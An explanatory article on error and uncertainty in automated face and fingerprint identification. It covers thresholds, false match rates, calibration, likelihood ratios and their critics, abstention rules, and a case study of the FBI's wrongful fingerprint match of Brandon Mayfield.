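# Uncertainty and Error in AI Identification: Lessons from Forensic Science

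## What an identification system reports

Automated biometric identification uses software to work out whose face, fingerprint or other bodily trace an image shows. Police forces run it on stills from security cameras and marks from crime scenes, and border agencies run it on travellers. The software measures resemblance, and someone then has to use that measurement to judge who the person is and sometimes whether to arrest them.

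The phrase "93% match" comes from the case of Robert Dillon, a Florida man whom police arrested in 2024. His lawyers explain in the *First Amended Complaint* (2026) that such a number measures how close two mathematical templates are to each other. It does not mean that 93 of every 100 such matches are correct, though that is the natural reading. Some vendors show the number as a percentage, and others use a scale up to 1,000 or some other form. Many call it a "confidence score", which adds to the confusion.

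### From probe image to candidate list

A face search starts with a probe image, a picture of the unknown person that may come from a shop's camera, a doorbell video or a social media post. The software finds the face, adjusts it to a standard position and size, and passes it through a neural network that converts it into a template, a long list of numbers. Developers train the network to produce more similar templates for two pictures of the same person than for pictures of different people.

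The software compares the face with a gallery, a database of known people whose photographs it has already converted into templates. When British police search for a face after an event, the gallery is the custody photographs on the Police National Database. This gallery holds about 19 million images, and police search it around 25,000 times a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of an accuracy test.

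The software compares the probe's template with those in the gallery and gives each pair a similarity score, a number for how alike the two samples are. It returns the highest-scoring entries as a candidate list, sorted by score. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), the test behind the Home Office summary, explains that two settings determine what the operator sees: the maximum number of candidates and the threshold, which is the minimum score an entry needs to be listed.

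An agency can also do without a threshold. In *Face Recognition*, a set of slides from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Patrick Grother (2026) distinguishes two policies. In an "investigation", the system returns a fixed number of candidates, however low their scores, and a person looks through them. In "lights out" identification, the system itself accepts a result that scores above the threshold. If the person in the probe image has never had a custody photograph taken, a search without a threshold still fills its list, but only with the nearest lookalikes.

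Human review is the last step. In Britain, a trained operator compares the returned faces with the probe image by eye and passes any apparent match to the investigating officer, who looks again and weighs it with the other evidence. The Home Office classes the results as intelligence and "not evidential", so a match may direct an inquiry but is not itself evidence of identity. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) note in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers...* that many organisations elsewhere use staff with no formal training in comparing faces, or leave them no time for a full feature-by-feature comparison.

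All of this describes a one-to-many search, which looks for an unknown identity, whereas a one-to-one check, or verification, tests a claimed one. At a passport gate, for example, the software compares a live picture of the traveller with the photograph in their document and checks whether the single score clears the threshold. British police use one-to-many searches in three settings, according to a 2026 briefing from the UK's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST). They search after an incident, they scan passers-by with live cameras against a watchlist, and some officers use a phone app to look up a person who cannot or will not give a name.

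### Fingerprints

Fingerprint searches follow the same sequence. The probe is either a clean set of prints from a known person or a latent mark, a partial, often smudged impression that a finger leaves on a surface. The software records minutiae, the points where ridges end or fork, and ranks the prints in the gallery by how well their minutiae match the probe's.

Clean prints give good results. Biometric Update's *NIST relaunches 1 to N fingerprint biometrics matching evaluations* reports NIST's test of an algorithm from the vendor Tech5 on 1.6 million index-finger images. The algorithm missed the right person in one search in 1,000, at a setting where no more than one in 1,000 searches for people not in the database produced a false candidate. Latent marks carry much less information, and a search with one may return fifty candidates or more.

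Human examiners then work in four stages. In analysis, an examiner studies only the mark and decides whether it has enough detail to use. In comparison, the examiner places the mark beside a candidate's print and looks for agreement and differences. In evaluation, the examiner decides what conclusion these support. In verification, a second examiner repeats the work. The verification is blind if the second examiner does not know the first result.

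### Two error rates and one threshold

The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that score above the threshold. The false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between two samples of the same person that fall below it.

In this example, software compares ten pairs of pictures. The five same-person pairs score 0.95, 0.91, 0.88, 0.84 and 0.72, and the five different-person pairs score 0.78, 0.66, 0.51, 0.40 and 0.33. At a threshold of 0.80, the software accepts no different-person pairs but rejects one same-person pair, so the false match rate is 0% and the false non-match rate is 20%. At a threshold of 0.70, it accepts all five same-person pairs but also the different-person pair at 0.78, so the rates become 20% and 0%. No threshold eliminates both errors, because that different-person pair scores higher than the same-person pair at 0.72.

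Real algorithms work at far lower rates. On photographs of the kind that governments use, as Edakoth and colleagues report, modern ones can keep the false non-match rate below 1% with a false match rate below one in a million. For a passport gate that is plenty. For a search it may not be, since most search algorithms make as many comparisons as the gallery has entries. NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* gives the chance that a search for somebody who is not in the gallery still returns at least one candidate above the threshold:

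$$1-(1-\text{false match rate})^{N}$$

Here N is the number of entries in the gallery. When the probability of at least one false match is small, it is roughly N times the false match rate. At a false match rate of one in a million, that probability is about 16% for a gallery of 180,000. For a gallery of 19 million, a false match is nearly certain, and each search should return about 19 false candidates on average. NIST adds that a significant minority of algorithms work differently and do not fit the formula, and some of these hold the false positive rate steady as the gallery grows. With the other algorithms, an agency that moves from checking passports to searching a national database has to raise the threshold to keep the same protection against false matches.

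The National Physical Laboratory counted errors per search rather than per comparison. It tested the Cognitec algorithm then in use on the Police National Database. The laboratory used a gallery of about 180,000 images and ran 3,513 searches for people who were in the gallery and 3,914 for people who were not.

| Threshold | Somebody on the list, when the person was not in the gallery | Right person on the list, when in the gallery |
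|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.0% | 91.9% |
| 0.85 | 0.2% | 97.4% |
| 0.80 | 2.7% | 99.0% |
| 0.75 | 13.1% | 99.5% |
| 0.70 | 32.6% | 99.8% |

The probe images were mostly good photographs of 401 people from extras agencies and the police cadets, so the table is of little use for judging performance on grainy camera stills. It also averages over groups with very different error rates. At 0.80, searches produced a false candidate 0.1% of the time for absent White women and 9.9% of the time for absent Black women.

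*LFR understanding the results* (2026), Essex Police's guide to their live facial recognition cameras, explains that accuracy has to be expressed as two rates rather than a single figure. The Home Office summary gives only one rate. At the setting that police used, the algorithm returned a match in over 99% of searches when the right person was in the gallery. In the laboratory's table, a rate that high corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where at least 2.7% of searches for people who were not in the gallery also returned somebody.

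The choice of denominator can also make an error rate misleading. POST reports that the Metropolitan Police's live cameras raised 2,077 alerts in 2024–25, of which 2,067 were true, and puts the rate of false positives at 0.0003%. That rate is the ten false alerts divided by the millions of faces that passed the cameras. An officer who has just received an alert needs to know what share of alerts are false, which is ten out of 2,077, or about one in 200.

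Setting the threshold means choosing which error to tolerate. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, describe how Britain's National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold after learning in 2024 that the Cognitec system produced more false candidates for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The share of searches that yielded a potential match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were losing leads, and the higher threshold lasted only until the following month. Those two percentages don't show how many of the lost leads were correct. On the laboratory's good photographs, a threshold of 0.90 missed about 8% of the true matches, but a poor camera image can also lower a true match's score.

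### Good ranking, poor calibration

A system is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right, so that about 90% of the answers it gives 90% probability are correct. A system can rank candidates very well without being calibrated. For example, squaring every score changes 0.9 to 0.81 and 0.8 to 0.64. The candidates stay in the same order, but the old and new scores cannot both be correct as probabilities.

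In the Cognitec test, the algorithm put the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches where that person was in the gallery, but its scores did not match the percentage chance that the top candidate was the right person. Based on the table, the top candidate scored between 0.80 and 0.85 in about 56 of the searches where the person was in the gallery (1.6% of 3,513) and in about 98 of those where the person was not (2.5% of 3,914). A top candidate with a score in that range was therefore the right person a little over a third of the time. The same arithmetic gives roughly 10 right answers and 760 wrong ones, or about 1% right, for scores between 0.70 and 0.75, and about 96% right for scores between 0.85 and 0.90. Nearly half the people searched for in this test were in the gallery, and all three percentages would be lower if fewer of them had been.

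Scores from different products cannot be compared directly. Grother lists the results of several algorithms on photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. A 2025 algorithm scored them 0.4118, a strong match, because fewer than one in two million comparisons between different people would score as high. A 2014 algorithm scored them 0.562, a failed match, because one in 500 such comparisons would score as high. The lower score was therefore much stronger evidence. In a second test, the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), true matches scored from 3,981 to 18,922 and the best false candidates from 1,077 to 3,051. Because the ranges did not overlap, a threshold set between them produced no errors on those photographs. An officer is unlikely to read a score of 3,500 as a percentage, so in that respect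 this scale is safer than one that runs from 0 to 1.

### Likelihood ratios and categorical conclusions

Forensic scientists have another way to express the strength of a comparison. The likelihood ratio states how many times more probable the evidence is if the two samples come from the same person than if they come from different people:

$$\text{LR}=\frac{P(\text{evidence}\mid\text{same person})}{P(\text{evidence}\mid\text{different people})}$$

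If a given score occurs in half of all same-person comparisons and in one of every 1,000 comparisons between different people, the likelihood ratio is 0.5 divided by 0.001, or 500. This ratio alone does not give the probability that the suspect is the person in the picture, which also depends on how probable that was before the comparison.

A categorical conclusion gives only identification, exclusion or inconclusive, with no degree of strength.

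An officer might therefore receive a raw score, a ranked list, a likelihood ratio, a calibrated probability or a bare verdict. Sometimes the evidence is so weak that the system should abstain (decline to answer). Which of these should a system report, and how do officers, witnesses and jurors use it? When the answer is wrong, which institution catches the error, and does it do so before someone is jailed?

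## Theory: from a similarity score to a probability

Bayes' rule, a basic result of probability theory, shows how to turn a likelihood ratio into the probability that the suspect is the person in the picture.

### Prior odds and posterior odds

Let S stand for "the two images show the same person", D for "they show different people", and E for the evidence, such as a score above the threshold. Bayes' rule says that P(S | E) equals P(E | S) × P(S) / P(E), and the same holds with D in place of S. Dividing one equation by the other removes P(E) and leaves:

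$$\frac{P(S\mid E)}{P(D\mid E)}=\frac{P(E\mid S)}{P(E\mid D)}\times\frac{P(S)}{P(D)}$$

The posterior odds (the odds after the evidence) equal the prior odds (the odds before it) times the likelihood ratio. The probability is the odds divided by one plus the odds, so odds of 3 to 1 correspond to a probability of 75%.

*The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (2025) explains that in court, the expert is supposed to supply the likelihood ratio for this formula, and the judge or jury is supposed to supply the prior odds. The prosecutor's fallacy is to leave out the prior odds. For example, someone might hear that the software wrongly matches one pair of strangers in a million and conclude that the suspect has a one-in-a-million chance of being innocent.

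### A worked example

In this example, police search a gallery of 38.5 million people for a culprit who is among them. The gallery is the size of a database that police use in Florida, but the other figures are illustrative. The false match rate is one in a million, and the hit rate, meaning the share of same-person comparisons that score above the threshold, is 95%.

The search should return an average of about 38.5 false matches, and 95% of the time it also returns the culprit. The chance that any given match is the culprit is therefore 0.95 / (0.95 + 38.5), or about 2.4%. The odds form gives the same answer. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 divided by one in a million, or 950,000. The prior odds are 1 to 38.5 million, so the posterior odds are about 0.025 to 1. A match is strong evidence, but the prior odds are so low that any given person matched is still almost certainly innocent.

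Suppose instead that independent evidence, such as a list of people with a key to the building, first narrows the field to 1,000 people. The prior odds are now 1 to 999 and the posterior odds about 951 to 1, so the same match has about a 99.9% probability of being correct. But if the probe image is so poor that the false match rate rises to one in 1,000, the likelihood ratio drops to 950 and the probability to about 49%.

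| People who could be the culprit | False match rate of one in a million | False match rate of one in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 38.5 million | 2.4% | 0.002% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 49% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 99% |

Police can run the search first and then check whether the matched person had a key, since the order of multiplication makes no difference. But the other evidence has to be independent of the face. A witness who picks the matched man out of a set of photographs adds less than it seems to, because the software selected him for looking like the culprit.

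The example assumes that the culprit is in the gallery. If the chance of that is only 50%, the 2.4% falls to about 1.2%. The example also treats all scores above the threshold alike. In the National Physical Laboratory's test, the right person nearly always ranked first, so a likelihood ratio for the top candidate's actual score could be far higher than 950,000.

Whether a poor image raises the false match rate depends on the threshold. Cuellar, To and Mehrotra (2026), in *Accuracy and fairness of facial recognition technology in real-world, low-quality police images*, kept the threshold fixed and degraded computer-generated faces step by step. As the images got worse, searches for people outside the gallery returned fewer false candidates, while searches for people in it missed them more often. Bhatta, Pangelinan and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Blur and Resolution on Demographic Disparities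 in 1-to-Many Facial Identification*, used no threshold and counted how often the wrong person ranked first. By that measure, blur and low resolution made false identifications much more common. The two results are compatible because blur can lower the scores of lookalikes, so that fewer of them clear a fixed threshold, and still lower the true match's score enough for a lookalike to rank above it.

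An agency with poor images therefore has to choose between missing nearly everyone and lowering its threshold. Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of each choice in *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching*. They searched a gallery of 12,926 Black men, with two mugshots of each, using clear and artificially degraded probe images. With clear images, the threshold that balanced the two kinds of error was 0.495. At that threshold, with the most degraded images, the system accepted only 0.9% of the people who were in the gallery. Lowering the threshold to 0.322 raised this to 64%, but the system then also accepted 35% of the people who were not in the gallery.

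Those rates give a likelihood ratio for whether the person is in the gallery at all. With clear images, a result above the threshold has a ratio of about 500 (99.8% divided by 0.2%). With the worst images and the lowered threshold, the ratio is less than 2, so the result provides almost no evidence.

### From scores to likelihood ratios

So far the evidence has been only that a score cleared the threshold. To report a likelihood ratio for every possible score, a system needs data on how common each score is among same-person pairs and among different-person pairs. Such a system would be useful to forensic face examiners. The *Interpol review of forensic image and video analysis, 2022-2025* describes their field as moving from categorical conclusions towards likelihood ratios, which the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI) and the international standard ISO 21043 recommend.

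Developers first collect scores from pairs of images, knowing whether each pair shows the same person. The pairs should resemble the casework. If police compare stills from shop cameras with custody photographs, the developers should do the same, using people similar to the possible culprits.

Next they fit a curve that converts a score into a likelihood ratio. The usual choice is logistic regression, which *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification* (2026) explains for disputed texts. It assumes a straight line between the score and the logarithm of the likelihood ratio:

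$$\log \text{LR}=\alpha+\beta\times\text{score}$$

The fitting procedure finds the intercept α and the slope β that make the known answers most probable. Same-person and different-person pairs must carry equal weight, because logistic regression produces posterior odds, with the ratio of the two kinds of pairs in the training data acting as the prior odds. With ten different-person pairs for every same-person pair and no correction, every likelihood ratio would be ten times too low.

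Suppose a fit using base-10 logarithms gives α = −14 and β = 20. A score of 0.70 then has a likelihood ratio of 1, which favours neither answer. A score of 0.80 has a ratio of 100, and a score of 0.60 has a ratio of 1/100. Scores from another product, or from this one on blurred images, would need their own α and β.

Finally, the developers test the fitted model on new pairs, because a test on the data used for fitting would overstate how well it performs on new cases. *Calculation of likelihood ratios for inference of biological sex* makes this point about skeletal remains.

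The highest scores are the hardest to calibrate. A sample of a few thousand different-person pairs is too small to show directly which score occurs once in ten million comparisons, so the likelihood ratio at that score comes from extending the fitted line beyond the data. *Feature-Based Likelihood Ratios for Forensic Science* (2026) shows how this can go wrong with a neural network for comparing glass fragments. In the worst of 21 training runs, the likelihood ratios were well calibrated in the middle range but not at the very small and very large values. Large searches depend on these extreme values, because with 38.5 million people in the gallery and no other evidence, a match needs a likelihood ratio of about 38.5 million to reach even odds.

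### Measuring the quality of likelihood ratios

The usual measure is the log-likelihood-ratio cost, or Cllr. van Lierop, Ramos and colleagues (2024), in *An overview of log likelihood ratio cost in forensic science*, define it as follows:

$$C_{llr}=\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{1}{N_S}\sum_{i=1}^{N_S}\log_2\left(1+\frac{1}{\text{LR}_i}\right)+\frac{1}{N_D}\sum_{j=1}^{N_D}\log_2\left(1+\text{LR}_j\right)\right]$$

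The sum over i covers the N_S same-person test pairs, and the sum over j covers the N_D different-person pairs. Each term is the penalty for one pair. At even prior odds, a likelihood ratio of LR gives a probability of LR / (1 + LR) that the images show the same person. The penalty for a same-person pair is minus the base-2 logarithm of that probability, which equals the expression in the formula. *The distribution of calibrated likelihood functions on the probability-likelihood Aitchison simplex* (2025) points out that this is the cross-entropy loss that machine learning engineers use to train classifiers, computed at even prior odds.

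A system that always outputs 1 gives every pair a probability of 50%. Every penalty is then the base-2 logarithm of 2, which is 1, so the average is also 1. Such a system doesn't change anyone's odds. A perfect system scores 0, and a system that scores above 1 is worse than one that gives no information.

Confident errors receive the largest penalties. For a different-person pair, a likelihood ratio of 2 has a penalty of about 1.6, and a ratio of 100 has a penalty of about 6.7. For a same-person pair, a ratio of 100 is correct, and the penalty is only 0.014.

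Cllr divides into a part for discrimination and a part for calibration. To separate them, analysts replace the system's likelihood ratios with the best-calibrated values that keep the pairs in the same order. The Cllr of the new values measures discrimination, or how well the system ranks same-person pairs above different-person pairs. The rest of the original Cllr is calibration error. For example, a system that gives every same-person pair a ratio of 2 and every different-person pair a ratio of one half ranks them perfectly. Its Cllr is still 0.58, all of it calibration error, because its ratios are far too close to 1.

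The total doesn't show whether a system overstates or understates the evidence. It also gives equal weight to misleading evidence against an innocent person and misleading evidence in favour of a guilty one, which van Lierop and colleagues note may not suit a court.

### Published values for faces

Macarulla Rodriguez, Geradts and colleagues (2024), in *Improved likelihood ratios for face recognition in surveillance video*, converted the scores of three open face recognition models into likelihood ratios. They tested the models on a 2015 ENFSI proficiency test with 17 comparisons between reference photographs and surveillance video. ArcFace had a Cllr close to 1 at best, barely better than no system at all. FaceNet reached 0.8. QMagFace, which takes image quality into account, reached 0.26 when the researchers weighted the frames by quality, and 0.13 when they paired images that shared the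 most attributes, such as pose and expression. The human experts who took the same test scored about 0.45.

The 0.13 deserves some caution because the researchers tried many combinations of models and methods on only seventeen comparisons, so the best result is partly luck. They also tried software that sharpens blurry faces. It made the images look better but the likelihood ratios worse, possibly because it adds detail that wasn't in the original.

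The review by van Lierop and colleagues covers 136 publications on automated likelihood ratio systems up to October 2022, 80 of which reported a Cllr. Values ranged from 0.12 to 1.662 for face comparison and from 0.0002 to 0.98 for speaker recognition. The reviewers had hoped to establish what counts as a good value but could not, because the choice of test data may affect Cllr more than the choice of method. They recommend that researchers test on shared public datasets.

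Human examiners' answers can also be turned into likelihood ratios. Aggadi, Moreton and Busey (2026), in *Do evaluative statements in facial identification overstate the strength of the evidence?*, did this with results from several tests of trained face examiners. In a NIST study, 57 examiners rated 20 pairs of faces. Adding up the counts in the published table shows that they gave the top rating, "strong support" for the same person, to 158 of 684 same-person comparisons and 4 of 456 different-person comparisons. Dividing the first rate by the second gives a likelihood ratio of about 26. The statistical model used by Aggadi and colleagues gives nearly the same value, 27, for the pair with the most support.

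In other tests the highest ratios were about 50, 264 and 506. Even a ratio of 506 gives a probability of about 34% when there are 1,000 candidates. On one ENFSI pair the model's ratio was about 10, whereas examiners typically used wording that the test's scale equates with a ratio of 100 to 10,000.

Some of these tests used deliberately difficult pairs, so easy casework would give higher ratios. Geoffrey Morrison, a forensic scientist, criticized earlier work that used the same method, arguing that pooled answers from many examiners may not represent any one of them. The researchers replied that they wanted to check the verbal scale, not to grade individuals. Pooling seems reasonable for that purpose, but a court hearing one examiner would still need that examiner's own record.

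### Objections to the likelihood ratio

The denominator of the likelihood ratio is the probability of the score if the images show different people, and someone has to choose the population those people are drawn from. In the National Physical Laboratory's test, false candidates were about a hundred times as common for Black women as for White women at a threshold of 0.80. If the hit rates were equal, a match at that threshold would be about a hundred times stronger as evidence against a White woman than against a Black woman. A ratio averaged over everybody would overstate the case against the Black woman.

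The remedy is to use a reference population that fits what the probe image shows. Choosing one takes judgement, and two competent experts may choose differently. Aggadi and colleagues acknowledge that every likelihood ratio depends on its reference data. If an expert states which data they used, the other side can at least challenge the choice.

Image quality raises a similar problem, since a line fitted to sharp photographs gives wrong answers for blurred ones. Developers can fit separate lines for different conditions. *Calibration of score based likelihood ratio estimation* found that calibrating by image quality or by facial features outperformed a single calibration for all images. Macarulla Rodriguez and colleagues got their best calibration from 20,000 images with the same attributes as the case, rather than from 20,000 random images or 20,000 of the same quality. So it isn't settled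 which conditions matter most, and each extra condition leaves fewer pairs for fitting each line.

A deeper objection is that a score discards too much information. Neumann and Ausdemore (2019), in *Defence Against the Modern Arts*, argue that likelihood ratios built from scores should not be used to update anyone's beliefs about a source. A similarity score measures how alike two faces are, but not how unusual they are. A suspect with a very ordinary face, for example, will score high against many strangers. The court needs to know how often a stranger's picture would score this high against this suspect, but a standard calibration estimates how often two random strangers score this high against each other. That rate is lower, so it makes the evidence against this suspect look too strong.

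Neumann and Ausdemore compared the two questions in simulations with simple numerical data, running each scenario 1,000 times. The ratio for two random sources overstated or understated the ratio for the specific source in ways they could not predict, though it overstated more often. In some runs, the ratio for two random sources counted against the innocent suspect even though the ratio for the specific source, which answers the right question, favoured him. They also show that some score-based methods can support two contradictory hypotheses from the same information.

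In *Common or specific source, features or scores*, Boonstra, Meester and Slooten (2024) reply that a score carries less information than the full data but is not wrong. They prove that if a person updates their probabilities correctly on any piece of information, the expected loss from their best decision goes down or stays the same. Using a score is therefore at least as good on average as using nothing, and using the full data is at least as good as using the score. A score can lead to a worse result in a single case, but so can any evidence. On their account, the two questions are the same question, asked with different amounts of information.

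The proof is sound, but it assumes that the person knows how probable the score is under each hypothesis. In practice those probabilities are estimated from calibration data, and if the data don't fit the case, the theorem's guarantee doesn't hold. So the reply justifies using scores in principle, but the warning about the ordinary-looking suspect still applies to any system that uses one calibration for everybody. A partial solution is to compare the suspect's photograph with pictures of many strangers and use those scores to estimate the denominator of the ratio.

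The more complete solution is to model the features directly. *Feature-Based Likelihood Ratios for Forensic Science* does this for glass and reports a Cllr of 0.0225 in a typical run. About 30% of that was calibration error, compared with about 70% for an earlier model on comparable data. But this result is for glass, and Neumann and Ausdemore themselves explain that researchers turned to scores because the features of complex evidence such as fingerprints are so hard to model.

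Supporters of the likelihood ratio argue that a forensic scientist doesn't know the rest of the case, and so should report the ratio and leave the prior odds to the court. Lund and Iyer (2017), in *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence*, object that Bayesian theory doesn't support this division. Under the theory, both the likelihood ratio and the prior odds belong to the person who makes the decision, and a juror is not required to adopt an expert's ratio.

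A juror can treat the expert's ratio like any other testimony, and give it less weight if the calibration data look sparse or unsuitable, provided that the expert discloses the data and the test results along with the ratio. An expert could also show the result for several prior odds, as in the table above. But a software vendor cannot report a percentage as the probability of identity without choosing prior odds for a case it knows nothing about.

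### When to abstain

*Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025) says the top candidate's score alone is an unreliable guide to whether the person in the probe image is in the gallery. It proposes checking how the candidate's other photographs rank. If the candidate is the person in the probe image, those photographs should rank near the top too, whereas a chance resemblance may depend on the lighting or expression in one photograph.

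Decision theory gives a rule for when to decline to answer. Boonstra and colleagues describe the general method, which is to assign a loss to each action under each possible truth and choose the action with the lowest expected loss. Declining to answer is treated as one of these actions, with its own loss.

Suppose, for illustration, that treating an innocent person as the culprit costs 100 units, dropping the real culprit costs 10, and abstaining costs 1, for the time it takes to look for other evidence. If p is the probability that the candidate is the culprit, then:

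- accepting the match has an expected cost of 100 × (1 − p)
- dropping the candidate has an expected cost of 10 × p
- abstaining costs 1

Accepting has the lowest expected loss when p is above 99%, dropping when p is below 10%, and abstaining in between. In the worked example, police would drop the candidate at 2.4%, abstain at 49% and accept at 99.9%. If abstaining carried a loss of more than about 9 units, it would never be the best choice.

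The costs are value judgements, and an agency makes them when it sets a threshold, even if it never writes them down. The rule also needs a calibrated p. A system that reports 99.5% when the true probability is 60% will accept when it should abstain, so the option to abstain does not protect against overconfidence.

Disagreement between several systems is another possible signal, and it doesn't require a calibrated probability. *Don't Guess, Escalate* (Boato, Montibeller and colleagues, 2025) proposes AI agents that check whether images, video and audio are genuine. An agent would choose among specialised detectors, weight their results by how reliable each is for the material, and report a calibrated confidence. It would abstain when the detectors conflict or the evidence is weak. It would also record which tools it used, so that others could repeat the analysis.

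This position paper reports no test of such an agent. Three of its five authors work at Truebees, a company in this field. The paper is about whether media are authentic, not who appears in them.

Pangelinan and colleagues tested a disagreement rule for face searches. They ran each search through ten versions of one face recognition model, trained on the same images from different random starting points. The rule accepts a result only if all ten versions rank the same person first. The idea is that a true match should consistently rank first, while different versions will tend to pick different lookalikes.

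With the most degraded images, the rule accepted 33% of the people who were in the gallery of 12,926 and 1.6% of those who were not. Acceptance was therefore about 21 times as likely for someone in the gallery as for someone outside it, a likelihood ratio of 21, compared with less than 2 for the lowered threshold. Across the galleries tested, when the person was present and the ten versions agreed, the match was correct at least 97% of the time. With clear images, the rule did worse than a well-chosen threshold. It accepted 6% of absent people, and its likelihood ratio was about 16, compared with about 500 for the threshold.

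A ratio of 21 must be combined with prior odds to give a probability. If half the people police search for are in the gallery, agreement among all ten versions makes it about 95% probable that the person in the image is too. If only one in ten is, the probability is about 70%. The test used mugshots of Black men that the researchers had blurred or shrunk, rather than real surveillance images. All ten versions might agree on the same lookalike more often in a gallery of tens of millions, which Pangelinan and colleagues name as the main open question. The ten versions were also near-copies of each other, and nobody knows whether more varied systems would do better or worse.

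Detectives and jurors have to understand the number these calculations produce. In the worked example, someone who takes "a likelihood ratio of 950" to mean that the odds of guilt are 950 to 1 would put the probability at 99.9% instead of 49%. We can learn only from experiments how often people make this mistake and whether different wording would prevent it.

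## Case reports: forensic misidentifications and how they were admitted

A case report reconstructs a single error from documents and interviews. The most detailed one in forensic science concerns Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer whom the FBI wrongly matched to a fingerprint from a terrorist attack in 2004. The US Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, a watchdog that covers the FBI, interviewed about 70 people and published its findings in *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006).

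### The Mayfield case

On March 11, 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people. Spanish police found a plastic bag of detonators in a stolen van, and the bag had a usable fingerprint on it. They sent images of this and other marks abroad through Interpol, and the FBI laboratory received them two days after the bombings.

Terry Green, a fingerprint supervisor at the laboratory, marked seven minutiae on the print and searched the FBI's databases, which held the prints of more than 47 million people. The software returned candidate lists of up to 20 prints, each with a similarity score. Mayfield was fourth on one of the lists. His prints were on file because police had arrested him as a teenager, on a charge that never led to a conviction.

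Green compared the prints on screen and on paper and decided that Mayfield's left index finger had made the mark. He then followed normal practice and did not compare the other candidates on that list. At that point, he knew only the man's FBI number and which finger the print came from.

His unit chief, Michael Wieners, looked at the two prints side by side and thought the match looked good. John Massey, a retired examiner with 35 years' experience, officially verified the identification on March 19. Under the FBI's procedures at the time, he knew that a colleague had already made it. Two other examiners looked at the prints informally and noticed differences, but neither completed a comparison.

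The largest difference was in the upper left part of the mark, which did not fit Mayfield's finger at all. Green concluded that this part came from a separate touch, perhaps by another person. Wieners later told investigators that the area gave him "heartburn from the get-go", but he accepted Green's explanation.

FBI agents watched Mayfield around the clock and secretly searched his home and office. They learned that he was a Muslim and had represented a convicted terrorist in a child custody dispute. They found nothing that tied him to the bombings, and no record that he had left the country. In an affidavit, the FBI treated the missing travel record as grounds for suspicion, reasoning that he might have travelled under a false name. The Office of the Inspector General called the inference about false travel documents unfounded.

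On April 13, the Spanish police reported that their own comparison of the mark with Mayfield's print was negative. Two days later, before finding out why the Spanish disagreed, the FBI laboratory replied that it was "absolutely confident". Wieners flew to Madrid on April 21 to present the FBI's evidence. The Spanish examiners had found eight points of similarity, but also differences they could not explain, including in the upper left part of the mark. The Americans went home expecting the Spanish to change their minds, but two Spanish officials later said that their side had only agreed to look again.

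In early May, reporters began asking about an American suspect, and the FBI worried that Mayfield would flee. Agents arrested him on May 6 as a material witness, a status that lets a court detain someone whose testimony it needs. The affidavit called the match a "100% identification" and gave the impression that the Spanish police were satisfied with it, which the judge took to mean that they agreed. Mayfield spent two weeks in jail, at first locked in his cell for up to 22 hours a day.

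The court also appointed an outside expert, Kenneth Moses. On May 19 he testified that the print was Mayfield's and cited 16 matching minutiae. The same day, the Spanish police told the FBI that they had identified someone else, an Algerian named Ouhnane Daoud. They had found documents with his name at a flat where suspects in the bombings had blown themselves up. His right middle finger matched the print, including the upper left part.

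The judge released Mayfield to home detention on May 20. On May 24 the FBI withdrew its identification and apologised to him and his family. The government later paid him a reported $2 million and apologised formally.

On May 24, the laboratory still did not accept that the mark was Daoud's. After an overnight review by four examiners, it declared the mark of "no value" for identification. One reason, according to Wieners, was that the examiners could make the mark fit both men, which should never happen. This allowed the laboratory to withdraw its identification of Mayfield without agreeing with the Spanish police. A senior FBI official pointed out that it also threatened the Spanish case against Daoud. The laboratory did not issue a report identifying Daoud until July 16.

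### How four experts agreed on the wrong man

Mayfield's fingerprint was unusually similar to Daoud's. Ten of the minutiae the FBI used to identify Mayfield were among those it later used to identify Daoud. Daoud was not in the FBI's databases, so the search could return only other people's prints. A search of databases that large is also designed to find the most similar prints, which are the ones most likely to confuse an examiner.

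Ken Smith, a fingerprint examiner who spent 14 years on a board that investigated complaints of false identifications, told the Office of the Inspector General that he had seen 25 to 30 of them. All but one involved candidates from a computer search. That suggests searches are riskier than comparisons with a suspect police found by other means, but he did not say how many correct identifications also began with a search.

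The similarity contributed to the error, but the investigators found that Green had also reasoned backwards from Mayfield's print to the mark, which they call circular reasoning. They could show this because he had recorded his original reading of the mark, seven minutiae, before he saw Mayfield's print.

After the comparison, Green changed five of the seven minutiae. He reclassified three forks as ridge endings and one ridge ending as a fork, and he moved another ridge ending by one ridge. Each change brought his reading of the mark closer to Mayfield's print. When the investigators checked the five against Daoud's finger, they found that Green's first reading had been correct for four of them. He also charted five minutiae that do not exist on Daoud's finger, which raised the number of matching points from 10 to 15.

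A likelihood ratio assumes that the evidence is fixed, but here the evidence changed once the examiner had a suspect. Counting the matching points could not reveal the problem because the comparison had inflated the count. The FBI's 15 points would have met the 12-point minimum used in several countries, including Spain.

The examiners also relied on very small details, such as pores and dots between ridges. None of the details they cited matched Daoud's finger. Wieners found one pair of dots "very persuasive", but it appeared on only one of several recorded prints of Mayfield's finger. When similar details did not match Mayfield, the examiners dismissed them as ordinary variation.

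FBI rules did not allow an identification if the examiner could not validly explain every difference. The examiners explained each difference separately, and each explanation was plausible on its own. But the investigators concluded that the explanations together required too many coincidences to support an identification that the laboratory called 100% certain.

Several members of an international panel that the FBI convened thought that automation bias was also to blame, because the examiners had trusted the search software too much. The Office of the Inspector General disagreed, because Green had searched at least seven other marks from Madrid without declaring a match. This shows that he did not accept whatever the software returned, but it does not rule out a smaller effect, in which a close lookalike seemed more convincing because it was on the candidate list.

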